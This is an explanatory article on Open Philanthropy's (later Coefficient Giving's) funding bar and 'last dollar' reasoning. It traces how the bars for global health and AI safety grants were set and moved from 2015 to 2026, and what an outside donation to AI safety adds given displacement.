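# Open Philanthropy's funding bar and the "last dollar" in AI safety giving

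## What a funding bar and a last dollar are

In philanthropy, a funding bar is the value per dollar that a grant must reach for a funder to make it. A funder's last dollar is the least valuable dollar it ever expects to give. Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that recommends grants and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, uses both terms. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, so its bar and its last dollar affect how much good other donations to the field can do.

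Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, stressed in the organisation's letter reviewing 2023 that it advises the couple and does not control their wealth. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both organisations and was Open Philanthropy's chief executive before Berger. He stepped down to work on AI safety and left in April 2024.

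### Five grants and $3 million

Suppose a funder has $3 million to spend and finds five possible grants of $1 million each, which would do 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 units of good per dollar. It should make the grants worth 10, 6 and 4 and refuse the other two, so its funding bar is 4. The three grants do 20 million units of good, an average of about 6.7 per dollar, but the average is a poor guide to what more money would do. The relevant measure is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar spent. A fourth million would go to the grant worth 3, and the bar would drop to 3. In a real portfolio of many grants, the last grant funded is only slightly more cost-effective than the first one refused, so grantmakers treat the bar and the marginal value as nearly the same number.

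By contrast, finding more good grants raises the bar. If the funder still has $3 million and finds a sixth grant worth 5, that grant replaces the one worth 4, and the bar rises to 5.

Now suppose the $3 million is all the funder will ever have, and it expects two more grant opportunities next year, worth 8 and 5. The best three grants over its lifetime are worth 10, 8 and 6, so its last dollar does 6 units of good. It should refuse today's grant worth 4, even though it has the money, because the million it saves will do twice as much good next year. This raises the lifetime total from 20 million units to 24 million. If the funder expected nothing better than a 3 next year, it should spend everything now.

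GiveWell made a choice of this kind in 2021, when it held back $110 million for later years. Devex's *GiveWell’s move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* quoted an objection from Joe Huston of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. He thought GiveWell was "undervaluing what can be achieved today".

### Giving now versus later

Karnofsky first worked through the problem in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (November 2015). Good Ventures wanted a recommendation on how much to give GiveWell's top charities that year, and could have given anything from nothing to more than $100 million. Karnofsky proposed capping yearly giving at 5% of the available capital. That was roughly the real return the couple behind Good Ventures might expect on their investments, so the capital would hold steady while the staff learned the job. Within the cap,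 a grant had to look significantly better than giving the same sum directly to the poorest people GiveDirectly could reach. He reasoned that cash transfers could absorb very large amounts at any point in the next couple of decades, so even the last dollar would not have to do worse than that.

A year later Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, called this the "last dollar" question and came to doubt that cash was a high enough answer. He listed four ways Open Philanthropy might one day find billions of dollars' worth of grants better than GiveWell's top charities. It might change its mind about the moral weight of future generations, or about that of animals. An outstanding cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness might turn out to have room for billions, or something nobody had thought of might appear. If each of the four has an independent 10%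 chance of producing a last dollar five times as good as the top charities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the saved money did no good otherwise, its expected value would be 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7 times that of giving to the top charities now.

On that harsh assumption, the argument holds only if the combined chance exceeds one in five. Karnofsky acknowledged that the inputs were guesses and called the conclusion "very tentative, unstable". He thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI systems within 20 years, and had so far seen few places to give in that field.

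A higher estimate of the last dollar's value was, on its own, a reason to give the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky treated it as only one factor and recommended $50 million, close to the previous year's level. His view had already reversed once and could reverse again, and swings of over $100 million a year would have made planning very hard for the charities and other donors. He was also uneasy about relying entirely on unconventional causes.

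### The bar as a number

In global health, Open Philanthropy states its bar as a multiple. A grant scores 1x if each dollar does as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The calculation assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. GiveDirectly's recipients had very roughly a hundredth of the $50,000 income, so cash transfers scored 100x, and Open Philanthropy made that its first bar.

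Berger raised the bar in July 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. By the end of 2018, GiveWell had seven top charities that it rated at about 5 to 15 times the value of cash, and they had room for about $290 million more in the short term. While they could still use more money, it made little sense to fund anything that merely beat cash. Since cash was valued at 100x, these charities were worth 500x to 1,500x, which Berger rounded to 1,000x.

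Few of Open Philanthropy's own grants in American policy and scientific research reached the new level of 1,000x. Berger collected 33 of the larger ones, worth $73 million, for which staff had made rough estimates in advance. All 33 were estimated at 100x or better, but only eight reached 1,000x, and a single grant to the research project Target Malaria accounted for more than half the money in those eight. The estimates were probably generous, since staff made them for grants they already wanted to recommend. Weighted by dollars, the average of the 33 was still slightly above 1,000x, because a few large grants with very high expected returns can raise a portfolio's average above the bar even when most of its grants fall below it.

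Turning the multiple into a price requires a dollar value for health. Favaloro and Berger (2021), in *Technical Updates to Our Global Health and Wellbeing Cause Prioritization Framework*, doubled Open Philanthropy's value for a year of healthy life from $50,000 to $100,000, measured in dollars to someone on $50,000 a year. At 1,000x, a health grant must therefore buy a year of healthy life for $100 ($100,000 divided by 1,000), and at 2,000x for $50. They left the bar at about 1,000x, which became easier to reach because health now counted for more. For GiveWell's usual mix of benefits, the real standard fell by about a fifth.

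Favaloro and Berger were not confident that the bar, or the estimates they compared with it, were accurate to within a factor of two. Plant (2022) pointed out in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework* that the method in practice compares only two outcomes, higher income and added years of life. The method also covers only global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy never put the far future on the same scale and has published no such numerical bar for AI safety.

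The bar does not decide every grant. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) described GiveWell as close to the ideal of funding a single list of grants in order of cost-effectiveness until the budget runs out. Open Philanthropy relied more on annual budgets for each programme and largely let the programme's staff choose the grants. Excluding GiveWell, about 75% of its projected global health and wellbeing spending for 2024 followed from budgets it had already promised. Berger and Oehlsen expected some individual grants to fall below the bar. The bar mattered more when Open Philanthropy decided whether to open a new programme.

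### Why Coefficient Giving wants its bar to match GiveWell's

If one funder makes grants down to a bar of 4 units of good per dollar, and another only has enough money to go down to 6, moving a dollar from the first to the second does 2 more units of good. The gain disappears only when the two bars are equal. Coefficient Giving applies this reasoning to GiveWell, which it can fund as much or as little as it likes.

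The two organisations use different units, however. GiveWell (2026) measures in multiples of the good done by giving extra cash to a person living on $2.15 a day. To convert between the units, researchers at each organisation assessed a sample of the other's grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), its estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. Its estimates for its own grants, many of them long-shot bets on policy and research, were about three times GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave both teams equal weight and corrected its figure for how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health. It concluded that GiveWell's recommendations were 44% better, relative to its own grants, than it had assumed. At the new conversion rate, 9x for GiveWell is about 2,000x for Coefficient Giving.

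At the same rate, Coefficient Giving's bar since July 2026, about 1,000x, is roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's own threshold is 6x, a third higher. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lists that gap as the first reason for sending GiveWell more money. But a single revision of the exchange rate had just moved the comparison by more than the gap itself, so the difference may not be real.

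### How more money lowers a bar

The published bars for global health and wellbeing have moved with the money available, though other things have moved them as well.

| Date | Bar | Price of a year of healthy life at the bar | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | about 1,000x | $50 | GiveWell had found more and better charities |
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $100 | Health counted for more; more money expected |
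| October 2023 | just over 2,000x | about $50 | Assets down by a third since 2021; more money for catastrophic risks; better grants found |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $50 | Assets up by half since 2023; better grants found |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $100 | Much more money expected from Good Ventures and others |

In the December 2025 entry, the bar fell only from 2,100x to 2,000x, even though Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% in two years. Coefficient Giving attributed the small drop to new programmes, such as its lead poisoning fund, which had found more grants with high returns. In the five-grant example, this is like adding the sixth grant and increasing the budget at the same time.

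Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July of that year it raised the sum to $1 billion. By comparison, GiveWell (2026) reports that it raised $616 million from all its donors in its 2025 reporting year. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced another $3.5 billion in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Together with the 2026 money, the commitments total $4.5 billion over three years.

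GiveWell sets its threshold so that it expects to be able to fund everything above it. It lowered the threshold from 8x to 6x in the first half of 2026 as its income forecasts rose. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) estimates that this change might lead to about $90 million in additional grants that year.

The size of the cut is close to what an older model predicts. Favaloro and Berger assumed that the value of GiveWell's marginal dollar is inversely proportional to total funding to the power 0.375, so doubling the funding lowers it by 23%. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, about 2.4 times as much. The formula predicts that this increase would lower the bar from 8x to about 5.8x. The match is partly luck, since GiveWell had also doubled its research staff in two years and foreign aid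 cuts had opened new funding gaps. Both would tend to keep the bar high. For research and advocacy, which depend more on people, Favaloro and Berger expected returns closer to logarithmic, where doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar.

Much of the money that justifies the lower bars has not arrived yet. Coefficient Giving said it was spending faster because it expected far more funding later, which would make good grants harder to find. In the terms of 2016, it now expected its last dollar to do less good, so more of today's grants could do better than that. It warned that the expected funds depend on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.

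Lowering the bar does not make the best grants worse. Reid's examples from 2026 include $10 million for contraceptives and other reproductive health supplies, which GiveWell rated at about 19x and would have approved under the old threshold too. New money funds grants at the bottom of the list, between 6x and 8x, and these are also the grants that matter to an outside donor deciding whether to add more. Their value is now much closer to that of plain cash. GiveWell now estimates that GiveDirectly's main programme does three to four times as much good as it used to think, or three to four times the benchmark. A grant that just reaches 6x is therefore only one and a half to two times as good as the cash transfers that Karnofsky took as the floor in 2015.

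## How the bar for AI safety grants has been set and moved

Open Philanthropy once tried to estimate the value of its last longtermist dollar. It called grants "longtermist" if they aimed mainly to protect the far future. In practice, these were grants for work on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the best ways of doing good. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, described the attempt in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 podcast interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

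### A floor for the last dollar

Cotra wanted a longtermist equivalent of GiveDirectly, a single programme that could absorb nearly all the money without its returns falling much. AI safety could not fill this role because the field was small, its work was mostly thinking, which is cheap, and Open Philanthropy was unsure it could find enough people to fund. Biotechnology, by contrast, is expensive and already employed many scientists who could do useful work on pandemics.

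The programme Cotra chose would speed up the response to new pathogens. Developing a vaccine or antiviral drug and starting to distribute it took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending could cut that to between a few weeks and a month. The money would pay for stockpiles, vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, and tools that sequence a new virus on the spot and predict which molecules will bind to it.

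Cotra's calculation assumed that the world would get this ability eventually, and that the money would only bring it forward. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the programme would remove some fraction of one year's existential risk from pathogens (the risk that they wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future). Dividing the cost, in the billions, by that reduction in risk gave about $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, the last dollar would buy risk reduction at $20 billion per 0.01 percentage point (one ten-thousandth). She considered this a good price, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output.

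She also called the estimate conservative, because Open Philanthropy would not spend all its money on biosecurity and she believed that grants on AI risk did more good per dollar. She had just begun a second estimate, closer to a best guess, that would divide the money among about ten interventions and focus on AI.

Readers disagreed about how useful such a floor was. A floor only identifies grants to refuse, whereas a funder that knows the most its last dollar could achieve can safely approve every grant that beats it. One critic thought that the longtermist projects Open Philanthropy was narrowly turning down were already much better than $20 billion per 0.01 point. If so, the floor was too low to affect those decisions.

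But Cotra had built the floor to help decide how to divide the fortune between causes. She wanted to know whether there would be something reasonable to spend the money on if the longtermist portfolio received all of it, and she found that there would. This spending beats global health only for donors who also give weight to people not yet born. With 8 billion people alive, cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 expected lives, so doing it for $20 billion costs $25,000 per life, roughly five times the usual estimate for malaria nets.

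None of this changed how fast Open Philanthropy spent. It was finding fewer longtermist grants than it wanted, and was trying to fund nearly everything it judged better than the last dollar.

### The pause of November 2022

Two events in 2022 made funding much scarcer. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half, largely because shares in Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook, dropped. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, exposing a fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on AI and pandemics through the FTX Future Fund.

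According to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. The fund's collapse more than halved the funding Open Philanthropy expected for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns where it lacks better data, so by its reckoning the next dollar became more than twice as valuable and it had to raise its bar.

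Berger gave Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, as an example of a grant that no longer passed the bar. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy it when FTX's promises made money look plentiful. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. Berger regretted the damage to effective altruism's reputation, but he did not count the higher bar as proof of a mistake. If expected funding falls by half and every past grant still looks good, the funder had been spending too cautiously.

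Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments from that November until around the end of the year. Urgent grants could still go ahead if they seemed very likely to clear any new bar.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, explained how Open Philanthropy chose the new bar. The team leads first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They relied on rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition. Sometimes they split a grant, because the first million dollars for a project might rank far above the second. Karnofsky then merged their lists into one, mostly deferring to them.

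Karnofsky then asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. He assumed longtermist work would end up with 30 to 50% of all the money available, compared with about 30% of what the organisation had allocated so far.

Suppose the capital is $1 billion and earns 5% a year after inflation. If the funder spends $80 million a year, the first year's return of $50 million covers only part of it, and the capital drops to $970 million. The next return is smaller, the shortfall grows, and the money runs out after about 20 years. In general, capital earning a return *r* lasts *n* years if the funder spends this fraction of the original sum each year:

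*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At 5%, the formula gives 8.0% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50. The extra 30 years reduce the annual budget by just under a third, which is why Karnofsky thought the choice between 20 and 50 years mattered fairly little.

Finally, he divided the ranked list into tiers and compared the total cost of funding everything down to each one. He and his colleagues decided to fund tier 4 and better. They would also fund a tier 5 grant if it took little time to investigate and did not commit them to supporting the project for years.

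About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist money from those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's single best guess was that 55% would have passed the new bar. These percentages are shares of dollars, so a few large grants affect them heavily. A reader who searched the grants database counted 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up more than half of that money.

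Another reader asked how much more good a grant now had to do to get funded. Karnofsky had no good answer, since he had ranked longtermist grants largely because it was hard to put numbers on them. As a rough guess, the logarithmic assumption implies that funding only 55% of the old list raises the bar by a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

The ranking is slightly at odds with Berger's argument, a year later, that moving the bar affects global health more than catastrophic risks. He reasoned that global health grants cluster near the bar, while catastrophic risk grants range from far above it to far below. Yet Karnofsky estimated that nearly half the longtermist money had gone to grants between the old bar and the new one.

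### A bar from a budget and a bar from value

Open Philanthropy had based its bar on a budget, choosing the cut-off that led to a sustainable rate of spending. Karnofsky admitted that this was not the ideal method. In theory, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every present grant and of unknown future grants, and then apply the last-dollar rule to set the bar.

He had tried the first method and seen others try it, but none of the attempts had produced recommendations he trusted enough to override his informal judgement. Doing it properly would take far more staff time, which he preferred to spend on finding and assessing grants.

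A budget also requires assumptions about the future, but they are easier to miss. Karnofsky assumed that good opportunities would grow faster than the capital for a few years, and then at about the same rate. He left room for spending to double before reaching the level that would exhaust the capital in 20 years. This implies initial spending of about 4% of the capital a year, less than the assumed 5% return, so the fund would have grown at first.

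Karnofsky also could not describe the bar publicly in any detail, because he had defined it by comparison with particular grants that his staff knew. Several readers asked him to publish the tiers. One, who worked on starting new charities, said it was harder to predict what Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams would fund than what GiveWell would, and that this uncertainty discouraged would-be founders. Other donors could have used such a list to find good projects just below the cut-off.

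Opponents replied that a public list would rank organisations, whereas the staff had ranked only grants. Most of the information behind each placing would remain private, and grantees would dispute the results. The ranking was also hasty, perhaps accurate only to within a tier. Leaders of a few organisations, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, offered to have their own tiers published. Another leader made the same offer but withdrew it, expecting readers to misinterpret the numbers. The case for at least telling grantees their tiers privately seems stronger, since doing so would avoid most of these problems.

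### "Too slow"

Another weakness of the budget was that plans to make money last 20 to 50 years fit badly with the view that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within 20 years. Readers raised this at once in January 2023. Open Philanthropy answered that it might want extra capital for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to fund, and that even a 10 to 25% chance of a later arrival was some reason to keep money back. Its staff had also looked at the grants below the bar and did not think they were good enough to justify spending faster.

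Cotra had made a similar argument in 2021. She expected the best opportunities to come about five to ten years before transformative AI. Before then, people would know too little about the problem and too few would want to work on it. By the last few years, other funders might be giving plenty of money. Her median date for transformative AI was then 2055, which put the best years for spending around 2045 to 2050. The argument supported saving only as long as her forecast stayed that late.

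When Berger became sole chief executive in 2023, someone asked whether longtermist giving might shrink under him. Moskovitz replied that he expected it to grow. He thought they were "currently underfunding x-risk [existential risk] even without longtermism math", because the Future Fund no longer existed and he now expected transformative AI sooner. He added that they had not spent their full theoretical budget the year before.

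In March 2024 Berger announced that Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar and try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. He estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate the pool doubles in less than two years, so spending could double without a change in the bar. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money to other causes, and it had not decided which.

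One critic called Open Philanthropy's plan to double its spending on AI risk wildly conservative. He estimated that it had spent at most $150 million in the past year, so doubling would bring the total to $300 million, less than 2% of a fortune he put at over $20 billion. Many of the people who had thought hardest about the question expected human-level AI within ten years. Open Philanthropy blamed a shortage of qualified staff, and the critic suggested giving away more money per hour of staff time.

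A year later, Open Philanthropy conceded much of the point. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that this "rate of spending was too slow". The causes were difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. The organisation had been slow to recognise that better AI models were making such research more productive by letting researchers test predicted dangers on real systems. A bar based on a ranking of past grants is prone to this error because past grants are a poor guide to work that has only just become possible.

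Berger left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. The decision would depend partly on whether his staff could find enough good grants.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Commitments have grown very fast since then. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Emily Oehlsen, who leads that work, reported commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. She expected more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone.

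Other published figures differ because they cover different funds, donors or causes. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, adds up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which is not limited to AI. A May 2026 job advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, counts AI grants made with Good Ventures' money but not those from other donors Coefficient Giving advises. Smith (2026) gives the total for all causes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

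| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research only | $46 million | $157 million | not given | Berger |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |
| Public grants of two funds | not given | $400 million | $1 billion expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
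| AI grants from Good Ventures only | not given | not given | about $1 billion expected | *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September | Coefficient Giving |
| All causes | not given | over $1 billion | $2 billion expected | Berger; Smith |

The $2 billion figure is probably too low. The Next Web (2026) attributes about half of it to the GiveWell allocation, and AI and biosecurity alone would exceed the rest. Berger also told Smith that spending so far in 2026 was already more than twice the previous year's. But Oehlsen's totals are commitments, and some of the grants run for years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. So less than $1 billion may reach AI safety groups in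 2026.

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the growth. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and Oehlsen now expects it sooner than before. The second is that the organisation expects many new donors and wants the field to be large enough to use their money well. Groups need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

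Faster grantmaking explains part of the increase. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute for AI safety 12 days after their first conversation. If good grants had been waiting for attention, as Berger's admission suggests, quicker decisions would raise spending even if the bar stayed the same.

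Opportunities have improved as well. In March 2026 Berger wrote that many of the best grants were far above the bar, but that staff first had to recruit a founder or help build the organisation. He warned that this slow work might keep AI giving from rising much that year. Instead the total is set to triple, helped by some very large grants, the largest of which is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

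The bar has probably fallen. If the pool of good grants had kept growing by 50% a year, $168 million in 2024 would have become about $380 million in 2026, well short of $1 billion. A shorter spending deadline also lowers a bar based on budget. In Karnofsky's formula, cutting the time that capital must last from 20 years to five raises allowed spending from 8% to 23% a year, which nearly triples the budget without any new money. Coefficient Giving has halved its global health bar because it expects more funding later, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

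The drop is likely to be largest for extra money to existing grantees. Coefficient Giving now encourages them to ask for more, including for computing power and for higher salaries to compete for talent. In the 2023 ranking, a project's second million dollars could rank well below its first. Higher pay also lowers the value of each dollar unless it attracts or keeps better people.

Coefficient Giving still has a bar, and expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones". In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its AI staff said one reason some strong organisations still lack money is that they could put more to good use, "but not above our ROI bar on the current margin".

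The bar could also rise again, as it did in 2022. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the wealth of Moskovitz and of Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to the field, depends heavily on AI companies. He asks what would happen if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted thought the loss might not matter much, since money for AI safety could be worth far less if AI had stalled.

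## What an extra donation to AI safety changes

If an outside donor pays for a grant that Coefficient Giving would have made anyway, Coefficient Giving's money goes somewhere else, an effect called displacement. The donor's real contribution is whatever that money achieves there.

In the five-grant example, the funder paid for the grants worth 10, 6 and 4 units per dollar and refused those worth 3 and 2. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to the grant worth 6. The funder moves its own $1 million to the grant worth 3, and the total rises from 20 million units to 23 million. The donation therefore adds 3 units per dollar, half of the 6 that the grant itself produces. Donating to the grant worth 10 would also have added 3 units per dollar.

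The result changes if the funder would never have paid. Suppose it refuses to consider another grant, worth 8, because the work is politically awkward. A donor who pays for that grant frees none of the funder's money, so the donation adds the full 8.

A donor who finds and funds a good grant that nobody has assessed also adds its full value, though part of that value comes from finding it. Suppose the new grant is worth 7. If the donor only told the funder about it, the funder would pay for it instead of the grant worth 4, a gain of 3. The donor's $1 million adds the other 4, because the funder can then still pay for the grant worth 4.

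In practice, a donation may displace a funder's money only when a grant comes up for renewal and the funder sees what other income the group has. The freed money may also leave AI safety, since Good Ventures funds global health and farm animal welfare too. If it is spent on malaria nets, a donor who cares only about AI safety gains nothing from it.

### Freed money and freed time

Now suppose the funder has $5 million, enough for all five grants, but its staff can assess only three this year. It funds the grants worth 10, 6 and 4 and saves $2 million, which it expects will eventually do 1 unit of good per dollar.

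If a donor pays for the grant worth 6 after the staff have assessed it, the funder saves another $1 million, and the gain is only 1 unit per dollar. The gain rises to 3 if the donor finds and assesses that grant before the staff start on it, because the staff then have time for the grant worth 3. The freed money accounts for 1 of those units and the freed time for the other 2.

Peter Favaloro, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical AI safety work too much for a year or two. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants worldwide. But freeing grantmakers' time is valuable only if there are good grants to fund. When Favaloro and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were surprised at how few excellent technical grants were ready to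 fund.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The clearest real cases of the grant worth 8 date from 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas and would not enter new ones by default. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities. It said it made the decision because its leaders had limited time and energy.

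Moskovitz explained further in a long exchange with grantees that every area he funded used up not only money but also his attention, capacity for stress and political influence, which he considered scarcer. He said he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He would rather "leave potential value on the table" than stay responsible for work he lacked conviction about.

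Good Ventures did not publish a list of the kinds of work it had stopped funding, so Benjamin Todd compiled his own in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024). It included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, outreach to high school students, and the rationality community, a movement focused on clear reasoning that grew up around the online forum LessWrong.

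Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. More donors would make the field's income steadier and reduce the demands on Good Ventures' leaders, who might then support more themselves. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that took up those leaders' attention, so he expected the opportunities left for other donors to look stronger.

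The 2024 list is no longer a reliable guide. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Moskovitz is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong. The platform's members split the cost of grants without committing money in advance, which should make it easier to agree on who pays for a project several of them like.

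### Gaps that donors and grantees have named

Small grants to individuals are a funding gap that Good Ventures did not create deliberately. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss individuals, new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and anyone who needed money quickly. He suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors", who back promising groups early and pass them on to Open Philanthropy when they grow.

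The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, argued in late 2024 that it needed well over $1 million a year. It estimated that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work, and that more than two-thirds of the researchers in a typical cohort at MATS, a training programme, applied to it. The fund was arguing for its own budget, and a large number of applications doesn't prove that many of them were good. Still, the three main sources of small grants (the Long-Term Future Fund, the open platform Manifund and the training organisation BlueDot Impact) together handle only about $13 million a year.

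By Todd's count, probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Other donors have begun to respond, including Astralis Foundation, whose call for proposals *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* closed in October 2026 and offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

It is less clear that right-of-centre groups lack money. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff said that its various donors had millions of dollars available, maybe tens of millions, and that years of searching had turned up few proposals above the bar. A critic replied that the staff did not know most of the people who could do such work. If the staff member was right, an outside donation to a strong conservative group mostly replaces money that another donor would have given.

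Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, but individuals can. Todd also thought that the political arm of the Center for AI Safety could use more than the $1.6 million it had just received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances. The Center, a research and advocacy organisation, was getting nothing from Open Philanthropy. The AI industry has since given much larger sums. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards. Donors with no stake in an AI company could help such groups stay independent of the firms they want to regulate.

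The last of these gaps is funding for grassroots campaigners such as PauseAI and Stop AI. One organiser argues that protest groups need money before any crash in AI shares, so that they are ready to put pressure on the weakened companies. The organiser was also recommending particular coaches for donors to pay, so the argument was partly a sales pitch.

If a large funder is not supporting a project, a donation to it will not displace that funder's money, but the funder may have stayed out because it looked at the work and found it poor. In the five-grant example, funding the rejected grant worth 2 does less good than displacing the funder's money, which gains 3. Todd's list separated groups that Good Ventures had ruled out from those that Open Philanthropy had judged below its bar, and donors need to make the same distinction.

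### Are these grants 2 to 5 times better?

In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published in October under its old name, the organisation said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some outstanding grants, including some to conservative policy groups.
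- Many groups, especially in policy, need a mix of donors. European groups benefit from European money, for example, and many top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source.
- Independent donors can make bets that Open Philanthropy misses.
- AI safety as a whole is short of money. Philanthropy spent an estimated 20 times as much on climate change.

The claim has to rest on the grants that Good Ventures declines and the groups that need other donors. A general shortage cannot explain the ratio, because it makes Good Ventures' marginal dollar more valuable too. Independent bets cannot explain it either, at least for donors who follow Open Philanthropy's own recommendations.

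Part of the benefit to those groups is what Open Philanthropy called an implicit match. If a group takes no more than half its income from Good Ventures, each outside dollar allows it to accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. But that matching dollar would have done some good elsewhere. If the group does *v* units of good per dollar, and Good Ventures' marginal grant does *m*, the outside dollar gains:

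2*v* − *m*

If a group is only as good as the marginal grant, the gain is *m* and the match adds nothing. For the gain to reach 2*m*, the group must be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and for it to reach 5*m*, three times as good. Both figures assume that no other donor would have supplied the missing half.

Todd's estimates provide a partial check, since he had helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He guessed that the groups on his list could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, and that they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the fund's latest round. The two guesses are reasonably consistent. If a group gets a quarter of the money it would otherwise have, its next dollar does four times as much good under logarithmic returns, and about 1.7 times as much under the more slowly diminishing returns that Open Philanthropy once used for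 GiveWell.

So a ratio of around 2 is plausible, while 5 would need unusually good grants. Open Philanthropy published no calculation for either. It also had an interest in the answer, since the article invited new donors. But few people were better placed to know which good grants Good Ventures had turned down.

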